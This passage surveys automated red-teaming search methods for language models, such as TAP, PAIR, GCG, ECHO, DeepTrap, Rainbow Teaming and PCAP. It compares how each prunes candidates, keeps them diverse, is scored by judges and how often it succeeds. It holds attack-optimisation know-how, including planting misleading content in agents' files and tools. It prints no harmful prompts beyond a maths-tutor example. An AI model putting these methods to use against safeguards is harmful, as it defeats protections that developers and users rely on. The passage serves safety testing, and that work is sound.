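A probe can also learn the wrong thing. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that did not. When a separate model had written the matched replies, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time on similar data, but only 51% of the time, close to chance, on pairs made in other ways. It had probably learned to recognise the separate model's style. For Value Probes, they recommend checks such as testing on scenarios that were not in the training data and retraining with shuffled labels, which should make the probe fail.

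### Other rules for choosing survivors

Top-w pruning keeps the same number of nodes each round, regardless of how well they score. A score threshold keeps every node above a set level, so the number kept varies from round to round.

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tests coding assistants using a tree of strategies that it keeps across many conversations. The program records how often it has used each branch and how often that branch led to a success, and it removes branches whose success rate falls below a threshold. If the target model later gives a type of response from a deleted branch, the program creates a new branch for it, so a mistaken deletion isn't always permanent.

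A success rate based on a few attempts is unreliable. A branch that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, but only a 1% chance of failing twenty. A success-rate threshold is therefore safer if it applies only after a minimum number of attempts.

#### Thresholds that tighten with depth

A strict threshold can end a search in its first rounds, when few candidates score well. DeepTrap, a system from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, starts with no threshold and raises it in equal steps:

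threshold in round t = β × (t − 1) / (d − 1)

With β = 0.6 and five rounds, the thresholds are 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The threshold rises because an early candidate may contain a useful but unfinished idea, while a later one has had several rounds of improvement.

DeepTrap tests AI agents by planting misleading content in the files and tools they use. It keeps at most w of the candidates that pass the threshold. If none pass, it chooses from all the candidates.

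The rules give very different numbers of survivors. In the table, eight candidates have reached round three of five, with w = 4. The fixed threshold is 0.4, with no limit on the number of survivors, while DeepTrap's threshold is 0.3 in this round.

| Scores in the round | Top-w | Fixed threshold | DeepTrap's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
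| 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In a good round, DeepTrap's threshold has no effect, because four of the candidates that pass would have survived anyway. In the second row, the threshold puts all the effort into one candidate. That saves queries if the candidate's score of 0.7 is right, but leaves no other candidate to try if the score was luck. In the third row, the fallback has an odd effect, because a round with no good candidates keeps more candidates than a round with one good candidate.

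DeepTrap's average attack score rose from 0.65 at the start to 0.75 after five iterations. But Yao, Liu and colleagues did not compare the rising threshold with a fixed one or with none, so it's unclear whether the rising threshold caused the gain.

Their method can also run a candidate several times and rank it by its average score. Averaging four independent runs halves the random error. In the formula from Dalal and colleagues, a score with Δ equal to σ would then support a pool of about eight instead of fewer than three. This takes four times as many runs, which might be better used on new candidates if the score is already reliable.

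#### Random survivors

Random selection can't favour a judge's quirks, and it needs no scores until the search is over. DialTree uses it during training when a tree has more than 32 nodes. A tester can also use it to check any ranking signal, by running a few searches with the usual ranking and a few with random survivors. If the results are the same, the ranking isn't worth computing. Dalal and colleagues similarly recommend a small trial run before widening a beam.

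#### A memory of high scorers

Pruning can discard a prompt that scored well but had better siblings. ECHO, the search by Wu and colleagues, saves the 25 highest-scoring prompts from all rounds in a separate memory so that it can report them at the end. Each new round still grows only from the latest survivors, so saving a discarded prompt doesn't return it to the search.

The memory shows how well the search's own score ranks prompts. Wu and colleagues had an independent classifier check the results for 520 goals. They first counted a success only if the top prompt in the memory passed, and then if any of the 25 prompts did.

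| Target model | Top prompt only | Any of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.7% | 81.5% |

The top-ranked prompt failed the check but a lower-ranked one passed for 150 goals on Gemma-3-12B and 75 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is partly because the classifier had 25 chances to pass a prompt by mistake. Even so, the highest-scoring prompt was often not the best one, which is a reason to keep several.

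#### Changing only the score

Like BEAST, many earlier attacks score a prompt by how likely the target model is to begin its reply with a chosen agreeing phrase. This score ignores everything after the opening, so a vague reply and a complete one can score the same. ECHO's small judge, HarmSig, instead scores the whole reply from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues trained it on 29,744 replies from real attacks, using the average score from three larger models as the label. They chose continuous scores instead of yes-or-no labels so that HarmSig could rank two similar prompts that had both failed.

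On Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, ECHO's top prompt succeeded on 66% of goals, compared with 30% for GCG, an older attack that favors prompts likely to make the model begin with an agreeing phrase. Wu and colleagues found that the model often began by agreeing and then gave an evasive answer. ECHO and GCG also change their prompts differently, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

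To separate the two, Wu and colleagues designed a test that uses the agreeing-phrase score in ECHO's search and leaves everything else unchanged, so any difference in success comes from the score. The test requires the target model's token probabilities, which ECHO doesn't normally need.

### Keeping the search on its goal

A ranking signal can only help select from the available candidates, and some of those may have drifted from the goal. An attacker model might return to the goal if its history contained an off-goal prompt and the useless reply that followed, because the reply would be evidence that the attempt had failed.

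Mehrotra and colleagues rejected this argument because in their runs one off-goal prompt tended to lead to another. A likely reason is that language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and an off-goal prompt becomes part of the pattern.

Off-goal prompts may also crowd relevant ones out of the beam, depending on how the judge scores them. If the target model flatly refuses every relevant prompt, those prompts get the lowest score, so off-goal prompts can compete for places even if they get the lowest score too.

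Beam width makes a large difference if, for example, about two thirds of the candidates are off-goal, all the scores are equal and the program breaks ties at random.

| Search | Candidates | Off-goal | Survivors | Chance that no relevant prompt survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP's settings (b = 4, w = 10) | 40 | 27 | 10 | 1% |
| PyRIT's defaults (b = 2, w = 3) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 20% |

With a 20% risk of straying from the goal in each round, a narrow search without a filter would probably do so within a few rounds, while a wide one would usually keep about three relevant prompts.

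The risk is greater if off-goal prompts score higher than relevant ones. In the maths tutor example, candidate B2 was a question about whether a £10 booking fee would explain a bill of £112. The tutor could truthfully agree, and a careless judge might give a high score to any reply containing "£112 is right". Pruning by score would then favour the off-goal prompt in every round, and a wider beam would only delay the loss of relevant prompts.

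A filter can use much less compute than a language model. ECHO checks, without any model calls, whether a prompt still contains the goal's main words or their synonyms. This check would catch a prompt about a different subject, but it would let B2 through because B2 mentions the same bill and sum. TAP's filter compares meanings, so it is more likely to catch B2, but it needs one model call per candidate.

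Conversations need a looser filter than single prompts. A TAP prompt has to draw out the failure by itself, so a prompt that leaves out the request is wasted. In a conversation, an opening question about pancakes may set up a later request in cups, and a filter that required the full request in every turn would remove it. Unlike DialTree, Jao and Lampinen's search has no relevance filter. Instead, a turn that leads nowhere gets a low predicted value.

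## Does pruning narrow the range of failures found?

A search that keeps its highest-scoring candidates often keeps several from the same parent, because these tend to have similar wording and scores. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes this in programs that write image captions, where most of the finished captions shared one high-scoring beginning and differed only slightly.

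A beam would lose variety even if the scores were random. In a full TAP beam, 10 of 40 candidates survive each round. Each survivor has three siblings among the other 39 candidates, so two given survivors have a 7.7% chance of sharing a parent. After five such rounds, the chance that they descend from the same node five rounds earlier is 33%. With PyRIT's narrower beam (b = 2, w = 3), the equivalent chance is 59% after four rounds. Ranking by score speeds up this loss because it favours groups of siblings over candidates with different parents.

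Stopping at the first success narrows the results further. When Morasso and colleagues ran TAP with five attacker models, it found between 0.43 and 1.24 working prompts per goal. A separate model sorted those prompts by strategy, and role-play dominated.

### Eight candidates from three strategies

Suppose a search for ways to get the maths tutor to accept 17 × 6 = 112 has eight scored candidates and can keep four. Of the eight, four present the sum as a ticket bill, two as a pupil's answer and two as part of a list to mark.

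| Candidate | Strategy | Score | Top-4 | At most two per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ticket bill | 8 | kept | kept |
| 2 | ticket bill | 7 | kept | kept |
| 3 | ticket bill | 6 | kept | deleted |
| 4 | ticket bill | 6 | kept | deleted |
| 5 | pupil's answer | 5 | deleted | kept |
| 6 | list of sums | 4 | deleted | kept |
| 7 | pupil's answer | 3 | deleted | deleted |
| 8 | list of sums | 2 | deleted | deleted |

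Top-4 selection keeps only ticket bills, so every later candidate will probably be a ticket bill too. If the tutor always adds that the tickets alone come to £102, the search may use the rest of its budget without scoring above 8. A limit of two per strategy keeps candidates from all three strategies, but lowers the average score of those kept from 6.75 to 6.

The limit also makes the surviving candidates less redundant. If candidates with the same strategy have a correlation of 0.5 and the strategies are independent, four ticket bills are equivalent to 1.6 independent candidates, while the mixed four are equivalent to 3.3.

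To limit how many candidates it keeps per strategy, the program needs a strategy label for each candidate, which may take an extra model call. A limit per parent needs no labels, but it fails to keep the strategies varied when two parents use the same one.

### What the coverage measures miss

The simplest measures compare wording. One is Self-BLEU, which was lowest for DialTree at four branches. Another is the number of distinct runs of n words in a set, divided by the total number of words. Both can count a reworded test as new, and both can miss a real difference between tests. For example, "Is it right that 17 × 6 is 112?" and "Is it wrong that 17 × 6 is 102?" are nearly the same text, but the first tests whether the tutor accepts a false answer and the second tests whether it gives up a true one.

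Embedding distance measures difference in meaning instead. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Synonyms get similar embeddings, but subject matter also affects the result, so a pupil's homework and a ticket bill may still be far apart even if both contain the same false sum. The cut-off for "different" is a convention too. Morasso and colleagues used 0.75, a threshold from earlier work.

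A tester can also sort the results into categories of strategy or harm and count how many categories have an entry. This count comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it misses failures outside those categories. Categories can also overlap, and *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) warns that nearly identical prompts can fill several of them. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies a similar search to AI agents, cautions that category coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

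#### Explored categories and failing categories

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared several search methods by the share of a grid of prompt types each filled. On Llama-3-8B, TAP filled 41.8% of the cells, PAIR filled 61.4%, and MAP-Elites, a method designed for coverage, filled 63.0%. These percentages are consistent with a grid of 625 cells.

This is the most direct evidence that a pruned tree explores less than unpruned chains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. If TAP stopped at its first success, as its designers intended, early stopping could explain some of the gap on a target model that fails so easily.

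A filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, PAIR had higher coverage, filling 395 cells compared with 227 for MAP-Elites. But MAP-Elites found twice as many cells with a failure score above 0.5 (146 compared with 73).

#### Repairing the model and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues ran a check that depends less on measuring similarity. They collected 15 sets of 100 prompts that attacked Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023, and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of the sets. On the other three sets, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The first 15 sets had therefore missed many failures, or the training had created new ones.

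### Penalising similarity inside the beam

Diverse beam search, the method from Vijayakumar and colleagues, splits the beam into groups. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group extends its own nodes, but ranks the candidates by an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score + λ × dissimilarity to the choices of earlier groups

The setting λ controls how much variety counts. In a simplified case, suppose the search picks two groups of two from the eight candidates for the maths tutor, and when picking the second group it subtracts 3 points from any candidate whose strategy has already been chosen. The first group is the ticket bills that scored 8 and 7. The other two bills drop from 6 to 3, so the second group becomes the pupil's answer and the list of sums. With a penalty of half a point, the bills would have scored 5.5 and been chosen instead. Unlike a fixed limit, a penalty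 allows the search to keep a third candidate with the same strategy if it scores high enough.

Vijayakumar and colleagues tried several measures of dissimilarity. The simplest penalised a word if an earlier group had used it at the same position in the sentence. This measure gave the best results, even though shifting a caption's words by one place avoids the penalty.

With a beam of 20 on a standard captioning dataset, the varied search raised the study's measure of distinct four-word runs from 5.67 to 13.44. The quality score for the best of the 20 captions rose slightly, from 27.3 to 28.1, while running time and memory stayed about the same. On a second dataset, the varied search was also better at finding a single good caption. Its top caption was on average about one and a half times as probable as the one that ordinary beam search found.

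Captions are an easier case than attacks because the captioning model can score every possible next word. In red-teaming, a penalty on shared words might mostly reward rewordings of the same attack.

Vijayakumar and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Li and Jurafsky, which lowers a candidate's score according to its rank among its siblings and needs no measure of similarity. The earlier method raised the four-word count to 8.94, achieving about 40% of the newer method's increase.

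*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores the surviving set as a whole. It puts the candidates' scores on the diagonal of a matrix and their similarities elsewhere, then looks for the subset with the largest determinant. For two candidates with scores p and q and similarity s, the determinant is pq − s². Two near-copies with scores of 8 and 7 and a similarity of 7 have a determinant of 56 − 49 = 7. A pair with scores of 8 and 5 and a similarity of 1 has a determinant of 40 − 1 = 39, so the search keeps the less similar pair. If every similarity is zero, the method becomes ordinary beam search. In machine translation, it produced more varied sets than ordinary beam search with little loss of quality.

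### Keeping the best candidate in each category

In quality-diversity search, the tester sets up a grid, called an archive, where each cell holds the best candidate found for one combination of features. A new candidate is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a strong strategy can't push out weaker ones in other cells. MAP-Elites is the standard version.

Samvelyan and colleagues adapted it to red-teaming with a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. In each round, their program picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. The attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and a filter discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original. If the rewrite passes, the target model answers it, and the judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt.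 The program keeps the more effective prompt in the cell.

Old prompts serve as starting points for prompts in new categories. To test whether this helps, Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B would get wrong, using a grid of topic, question word and length. The full method filled 97% of the cells. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, and its questions were less effective and more alike. Building on earlier successes increased variety here, probably because each rewrite had to move to a different cell.

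Removing the wording filter raised the share of archive prompts that succeeded against the target model from 92% to 99%, but it made the prompts more alike. Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused the same effective prompts across cells. The filter discarded about 24% of rewritten prompts before they reached the target model, so it wasted calls to the attacker model but no queries to the target.

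Against PAIR, success and variety both rose. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 harmful requests, using the same attacker model for both.

| Result | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Requests with at least one success, by Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Requests with at least one success, by a second classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

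The archive search did better than PAIR on both classifiers, although they gave widely different success rates for it. The query budgets are hard to compare because PAIR generated 2,000 prompts in total, while the archive's 1,000 were those left at the end of a search that had probably tested and replaced many others.

#### Later archive methods

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6 in each cell, instead of only the best one. Against Ministral-8B, a small open model, it collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. On one dataset, the best prompts from each cell had a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 54.4% for the original method.

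The larger collection isn't necessarily more varied. Both methods had similar scores for variety of wording, but Dang and colleagues measured their own method on only one prompt per cell, because comparing every pair in the full collection would have taken too much computation. The score doesn't cover the other 10,000 or so prompts. Their search could also write up to 20,000 candidates, 20 in each of 1,000 rounds. It ran faster than the original on two target models and slower on two.

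An archive can also fill up with weak results. In *T-MAP*'s experiments, one comparison method reached many cells, but mostly with attacks that only partly worked. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that training a single attacker model limits the styles and kinds of harm a search can reach, and it proposes building a varied set of attackers.

### Running separate searches for different personas

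Morasso and colleagues' method, PCAP, keeps TAP's pruning but runs several TAP searches in parallel. A language model generates a set of personas, such as a student or a specialist, and a second model rewrites the goal to suit each one. Each persona also gets a few strategies from a list of twelve. For the maths tutor, one search might use the persona of a pupil and another that of a shopkeeper. Pruning compares candidates only within the same search, and all the searches stop when one succeeds.

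The main experiment used six personas with two strategies each, 50 harmful goals and GPT-OSS 120B as the target model. Both methods used b = 3, w = 10 and d = 10 in each search. The last column divides the average queries per goal by the average number of working prompts. Each cell gives the figure for TAP first, then PCAP.

| Attacker model | Success rate | Queries per goal | Queries per successful goal | Queries per working prompt |
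|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% → 97% | 56 → 90 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 89% → 99% | 37 → 169 | 42 → 171 | 35 → 85 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41% → 98% | 69 → 136 | 169 → 138 | 162 → 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% → 100% | 30 → 88 | 32 → 88 | 24 → 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% → 99% | 53 → 99 | 77 → 100 | 67 → 40 |

Success rose with all five attacker models, but the number of queries also rose, by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.5. If every goal were equally hard, plain TAP's queries per successful goal would equal the average number of queries needed to restart it until it succeeded. By that measure, PCAP needed fewer queries than restarts did for two attacker models and more for the other three. Real goals vary in difficulty, so restarts would take more queries than this estimate. For a tester who wants many working prompts, PCAP needed fewer queries per prompt with four of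 the five models.

Much of the gain in success rate came from giving the attacker model more ideas to begin with, so separate beams may not have been the main cause. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker model, adding only the strategy descriptions to TAP raised success by 34.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 39.6. Adding only the personas mostly increased the number of working prompts.

PCAP's working prompts were spread more evenly over the strategies than TAP's. Morasso and colleagues measured this with a chi-square statistic, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread. It was 6.38 for TAP and 1.87 for PCAP. PCAP had an advantage on this measure because its attacker model received instructions based on the same list of strategies that the classifier used to sort the results.

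They also tried discarding candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.75, which removed 35% to 44% of candidates in each round. With Llama 3.3 70B, queries per goal fell from 90 to 62 and success from 97% to 95%. With Granite 3.3 8B, queries fell from 169 to 96, but success fell from 99% to 87%, slightly below the 89% that plain TAP reached with 37 queries. A small attacker model may write so many similar candidates that the filter removes useful refinements along with near-duplicates.

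### Growing a tree of strategies

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a tree of strategies instead of prompts. The system tests models that accept both images and text. The upper nodes are broad categories, and each leaf is a specific strategy that can produce many test cases. The system measures a new strategy's success rate on 50 requests, then either refines an existing strategy or adds another.

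It refines the most successful strategy that is above a threshold and has refinements left, with a limit of two each. Otherwise, a language model reads the whole tree and writes a strategy that differs from those already there. The threshold falls as the tree grows:

threshold = max( 0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1 )

Here N is the number of strategies so far, up to a maximum of 15. When there are three strategies, a strategy must succeed more than 32% of the time to qualify for refinement, and this threshold falls to 16% when there are nine. The search therefore favours new strategies early and refinement later. It keeps weak strategies, so they still help the language model avoid repeating itself.

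Li and colleagues tested whether the tree mattered by replacing it with a flat list, keeping the same limits of 15 strategies and five attempts per test case.

| Target model | Success, flat list | Success, tree | Diversity, flat list | Diversity, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.8% | 96.4% | 2.602 | 2.719 |
| Gemma3-27B | 87.8% | 92.0% | 2.608 | 2.731 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 87.6% | 2.538 | 2.705 |

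Success and diversity both rose on all three models. The diversity figure measures how evenly the strategies' embeddings are spread, and it depends heavily on the number of strategies. For a set of previously published strategies, it was 1.6 with five and 2.7 with fifteen. The differences in the table are consistent, but they can't be converted into a number of additional weaknesses.

Li and colleagues report an average time of 11.75 hours per target model. The settings allow up to 75 attempts per request (15 × 5), not counting repeated tests of refined strategies. Reusing a tree from another target model cut the time to 6.8 hours.

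### When one failure is enough

If a tester only needs to know whether a model can fail, finding one kind of failure is enough. It may then be better to use the query budget on the most promising strategy than to keep a diverse beam, which would use some of those queries on weaker ideas.

Whether this is right depends on how many queries are available. Suppose the leading strategy has a 60% chance of being able to work on the target model at all, and a second strategy has an independent 30% chance. A strategy that can work succeeds on 20% of queries.

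| Queries | All on the leading strategy | One quarter on the second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 34% |
| 12 | 56% | 59% |
| 40 | 60% | 71% |

Concentration is slightly better with four queries but clearly worse with 40, because a strategy that doesn't work on this target model will fail however many queries it gets.

For very weak and very strong target models, variety may not affect whether a search finds failures. In *Manifold of Failure*, every method reached the highest possible failure score on Llama-3-8B, even those that explored less than a tenth of the grid. On GPT-5-Mini, no method scored above 0.5. Between those extremes, a narrow search can miss failures. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker model, plain TAP found no failure for 42% of the goals on GPT-OSS 120B, but PCAP found one for almost all of them.

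In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) tested a method that writes "root" prompts as different as possible from recent ones, then explores close variants of each. They tried several ways of dividing a fixed total of 24 prompts between roots and variants.

| Root prompts | Close variants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 55% |
| 5 | 19 | 75% |
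| 8 | 16 | 60% |
| 24 | 0 | 55% |

The mixture of five roots and 19 variants did best, and the two extremes did equally badly. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests the test used about 20 goals. If so, the gap between 55% and 75% is four goals and could be due to chance.

Concentration also requires scores that show which failed prompts are closest to working. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts' scores in TAP tended to jump from 1 to 10 in a single step, though a better judge than the GPT-3.5 they used might have given more intermediate scores. If most failed prompts score 1, top-w pruning is choosing among ties, which would fit the strong results that Jao and Lampinen got from randomly chosen survivors. A tester could then spread the beam across strategies without losing useful information from the scores.

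## How does pruned tree search compare with other search strategies?

Instead of running a pruned tree search, a tester could put the same number of queries into separate chains of refinements, a batch of independent prompts, or a search that can return to branches a beam would have deleted. These strategies differ mainly in how they use the target model's earlier replies.

| Strategy | How it chooses the next query | What it needs from the target model |
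|---|---|---|
| Pruned tree (TAP) | refines the w best prompts of the last round | replies |
| Parallel chains (PAIR) | refines the latest prompt in each chain, however badly it scored | replies |
| Gradient search (GCG) | changes the tokens that the model's weights mark as promising | weights |
| Best-of-N sampling | draws another prompt, ignoring earlier results | replies |
| Monte Carlo tree search | returns to a branch that has scored well or had few visits | replies |
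| Evolutionary search | alters and combines members of a population of prompts | replies or token probabilities |
| Trained attacker | follows habits learned on other goals | replies |

### Parallel chains

PAIR uses each reply in a chain to refine the next prompt, but it never shifts queries from a poor chain to a good one. Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with TAP on 50 harmful requests and nine target models from 2023 and 2024.

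| Target model | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
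| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

Averaged over the nine models, TAP succeeded on 78% of goals and PAIR on 58%, with almost the same number of queries (35 and 37). TAP's maximum was 340 queries per goal, while PAIR's appears to have been 60. But on six of the nine models, TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries on average, so its higher maximum is unlikely to explain most of its lead on those six models.

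Extra queries may explain much of TAP's 36-point lead over PAIR on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP used more than twice as many. If all goals were equally hard, restarting PAIR on its failures until it had used as many queries as TAP would have raised its success rate from 24% to about 51%, closing about three quarters of the gap. Real goals vary in difficulty, so restarts would have gained less.

Llama-2-7B defeated both methods. If nearly every reply is a refusal, the scores tie and pruning gives a tree no advantage over separate chains.

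Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama Guard filtering the target models' replies, and TAP again did better on most models. But the PAIR runs seem to have had a smaller query budget this time. PAIR failed on 78% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo with an average of 15.3 queries, so its failed searches can't have averaged more than 20 queries. On Claude 3 Opus, PAIR averaged 50.8 queries and succeeded on 48% of goals, compared with 44% for TAP. PAIR's success rate there was twice its rate without the filter. A filter that only removes unsafe replies shouldn't help an attacker, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs.

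#### What other teams found

Two later studies, *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and the DialTree paper, compare their own methods with others, including both TAP and PAIR. The DialTree paper tested more recent target models.

| Study | Target models | TAP, average success | PAIR, average success | Models on which TAP did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
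| Mehrotra and colleagues | 9 | 78% | 58% | 9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 43% | 39% | 7 |
| DialTree | 12 | 22% | 18% | 10 |

TAP leads in all three, by 20 percentage points in its designers' own tests but only four or five in the others. Results for a single model can differ even more between papers. TAP's success rate on GPT-4o is 94% in the first study and 20% in the DialTree paper.

The studies used different goals and different judges. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide the search and to count successes, although they report that human labels gave similar results. The DialTree study counted a success only when GPT-4o gave the highest possible score. A search that stops when its own judge reports a success cannot try again if a stricter judge later rejects the result, so the choice of judge could account for part of the drop. The settings of the two methods may also have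 differed.

PAIR's results on Llama-2-7B also vary between studies. Mehrotra and colleagues reported a success rate of 0%, Chen and colleagues 7.5%, and Wu and colleagues 21%. These differences are larger than many of the differences between methods, so success rates for different methods can't be compared across papers.

### Gradient search

GCG adds a string of tokens to the tester's request and improves the string step by step. At each step, it uses the target model's weights to estimate how replacing each token would change the probability that the model starts its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. It then tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best.

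Mehrotra and colleagues took their GCG figures from the PAIR paper. GCG succeeded on 98% of goals against Vicuna-13B, the same as TAP, and on 54% against Llama-2-7B, compared with 4% for TAP. GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal. The Llama-2 result matters to a developer who has the weights because it shows that TAP almost always failed on that model because its search was limited, not because the model had few weaknesses.

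Gradient search isn't always the stronger method, even with the weights. Chen and colleagues report these results on open models:

| Target model | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 10.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 8.1% | 56.3% |

The two methods fail on different models. Llama 2 resisted readable requests but not optimised strings, while the Qwen models did the reverse. A developer would learn more from running both methods than from either alone.

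TAP and GCG differ less in computation than in query count, because a TAP query produces a whole reply, which a judge must then read, while a GCG query only calculates how likely a short phrase is. On Llama-2-7B, Wu and colleagues measured 126 seconds per goal for GCG and 82 for ECHO, their beam search method, which sends fewer than 1,000 queries.

#### Using the results on a closed model

An outside tester can't calculate gradients for a commercial model, but can run GCG on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the commercial one. Mehrotra and colleagues tested how well GCG and TAP prompts that had worked on Vicuna-13B transferred to other models. None of GCG's 50 prompts worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, while 7 of TAP's 49 worked on GPT-4 and 20 worked on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, or that GCG's strings transfer badly because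 they have no natural meaning.

Chen and colleagues found much better transfer for GCG than Mehrotra and colleagues, who saw 2 successes in 50. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GCG prompts generated using Vicuna-7B succeeded 22.2% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 45.6% on Gemini Pro. The source models differed, and a commercial model can change without notice, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how often GCG's prompts would succeed now.

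Transfer has limits for readable prompts too. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a much more recent OpenAI model, with prompts that ECHO had found on open models, using 25 prompts for each goal. The prompts succeeded on 10.0% of goals.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses no feedback between candidates, so it can run entirely in parallel and a bad early score can't misdirect later attempts. However, it also can't use the results of earlier candidates to improve later ones.

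If every goal had the same chance of success per candidate, the share of goals still unsolved would shrink exponentially as N grew. Because goals differ in difficulty, the easy ones fall quickly and progress then slows. Suppose the chance of success per candidate is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across goals. The average share of goals unsolved after N candidates is then:

1 / (N + 1)

The unsolved share is 50% after one candidate, 11% after eight and 1% after 99. If more of the goals have chances of success close to zero, the unsolved share falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where a is below 1 and gets smaller as the share of very hard goals grows.

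#### Best-of-N and beam search on the same base

Liu and Xiao added best-of-N and beam search to AutoDAN-Turbo, the earlier system whose strategy library they used. In each turn, the original system retrieves strategies suited to the target model's last reply and writes one prompt. The best-of-N version writes N prompts from the same retrieved strategies in each turn and carries the best one forward, so it also uses feedback between turns. The beam version searches for a good combination of strategies in each turn.

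Both versions used DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker model and judge, and a separate classifier counted the successes on 400 harmful requests. The table shows calls for one turn, and its beam figures are minimums derived from the algorithm. Because the strategy pool must be larger than w, a beam of width w makes w calls in its first round and, if combinations grow to at least two strategies, at least w × w in its second.

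| Search | Target model calls per turn | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 21.2% |
| Best of 2 | 2 | 71.0% | 72.4% | 22.4% |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 24.9% |
| Best of 8 | 8 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 26.1% |
| Beam, w = 2 | at least 6 | 68.1% | 70.3% | 26.8% |
| Beam, w = 4 | at least 20 | 76.4% | 83.6% | 28.0% |
| Beam, w = 8 | at least 72 | 81.3% | 84.5% | 33.7% |

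Liu and Xiao compare the beam of eight with best-of-8 and conclude that beam search is better, especially on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. But the beam of eight made at least nine times as many calls per turn. The beam of two is closest to best-of-8 in calls per turn, with at least six. Best-of-8 beat that beam by 11 or 12 percentage points on the Llama models and did about equally well on o4-mini.

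The best-of-N figures also give a rough idea of how much the larger budget could have helped. As the number of candidates rose from one to eight, the share of failed goals on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 31.1% to 18.0%, which corresponds to a = 0.26. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 14 times as many candidates. On o4-mini, the share fell only from 78.8% to 73.9%, so a was 0.03 and no practical number of candidates would halve the failures.

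If these rates continued up to 72 candidates per turn, best-of-N would succeed on about 87% and 90% of goals against the two Llama models, and on 31% against o4-mini. The beam of eight succeeded on 81.3%, 84.5% and 33.7%. This extrapolates a long way from a few data points, and the curves for the Llama models had already flattened between four and eight candidates. Even so, the extra calls could explain all of the beam's advantage over best-of-8 on the Llama models, and roughly two thirds of it on o4-mini.

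The o4-mini results still suggest that a beam might help by changing the combination of strategies. Eight versions of a prompt written from the same strategies hardly improved on one, while changing the combination seems to have helped more. But a best-of-N search could also draw strategies at random for each candidate, and Liu and Xiao did not test that.

### Monte Carlo tree search

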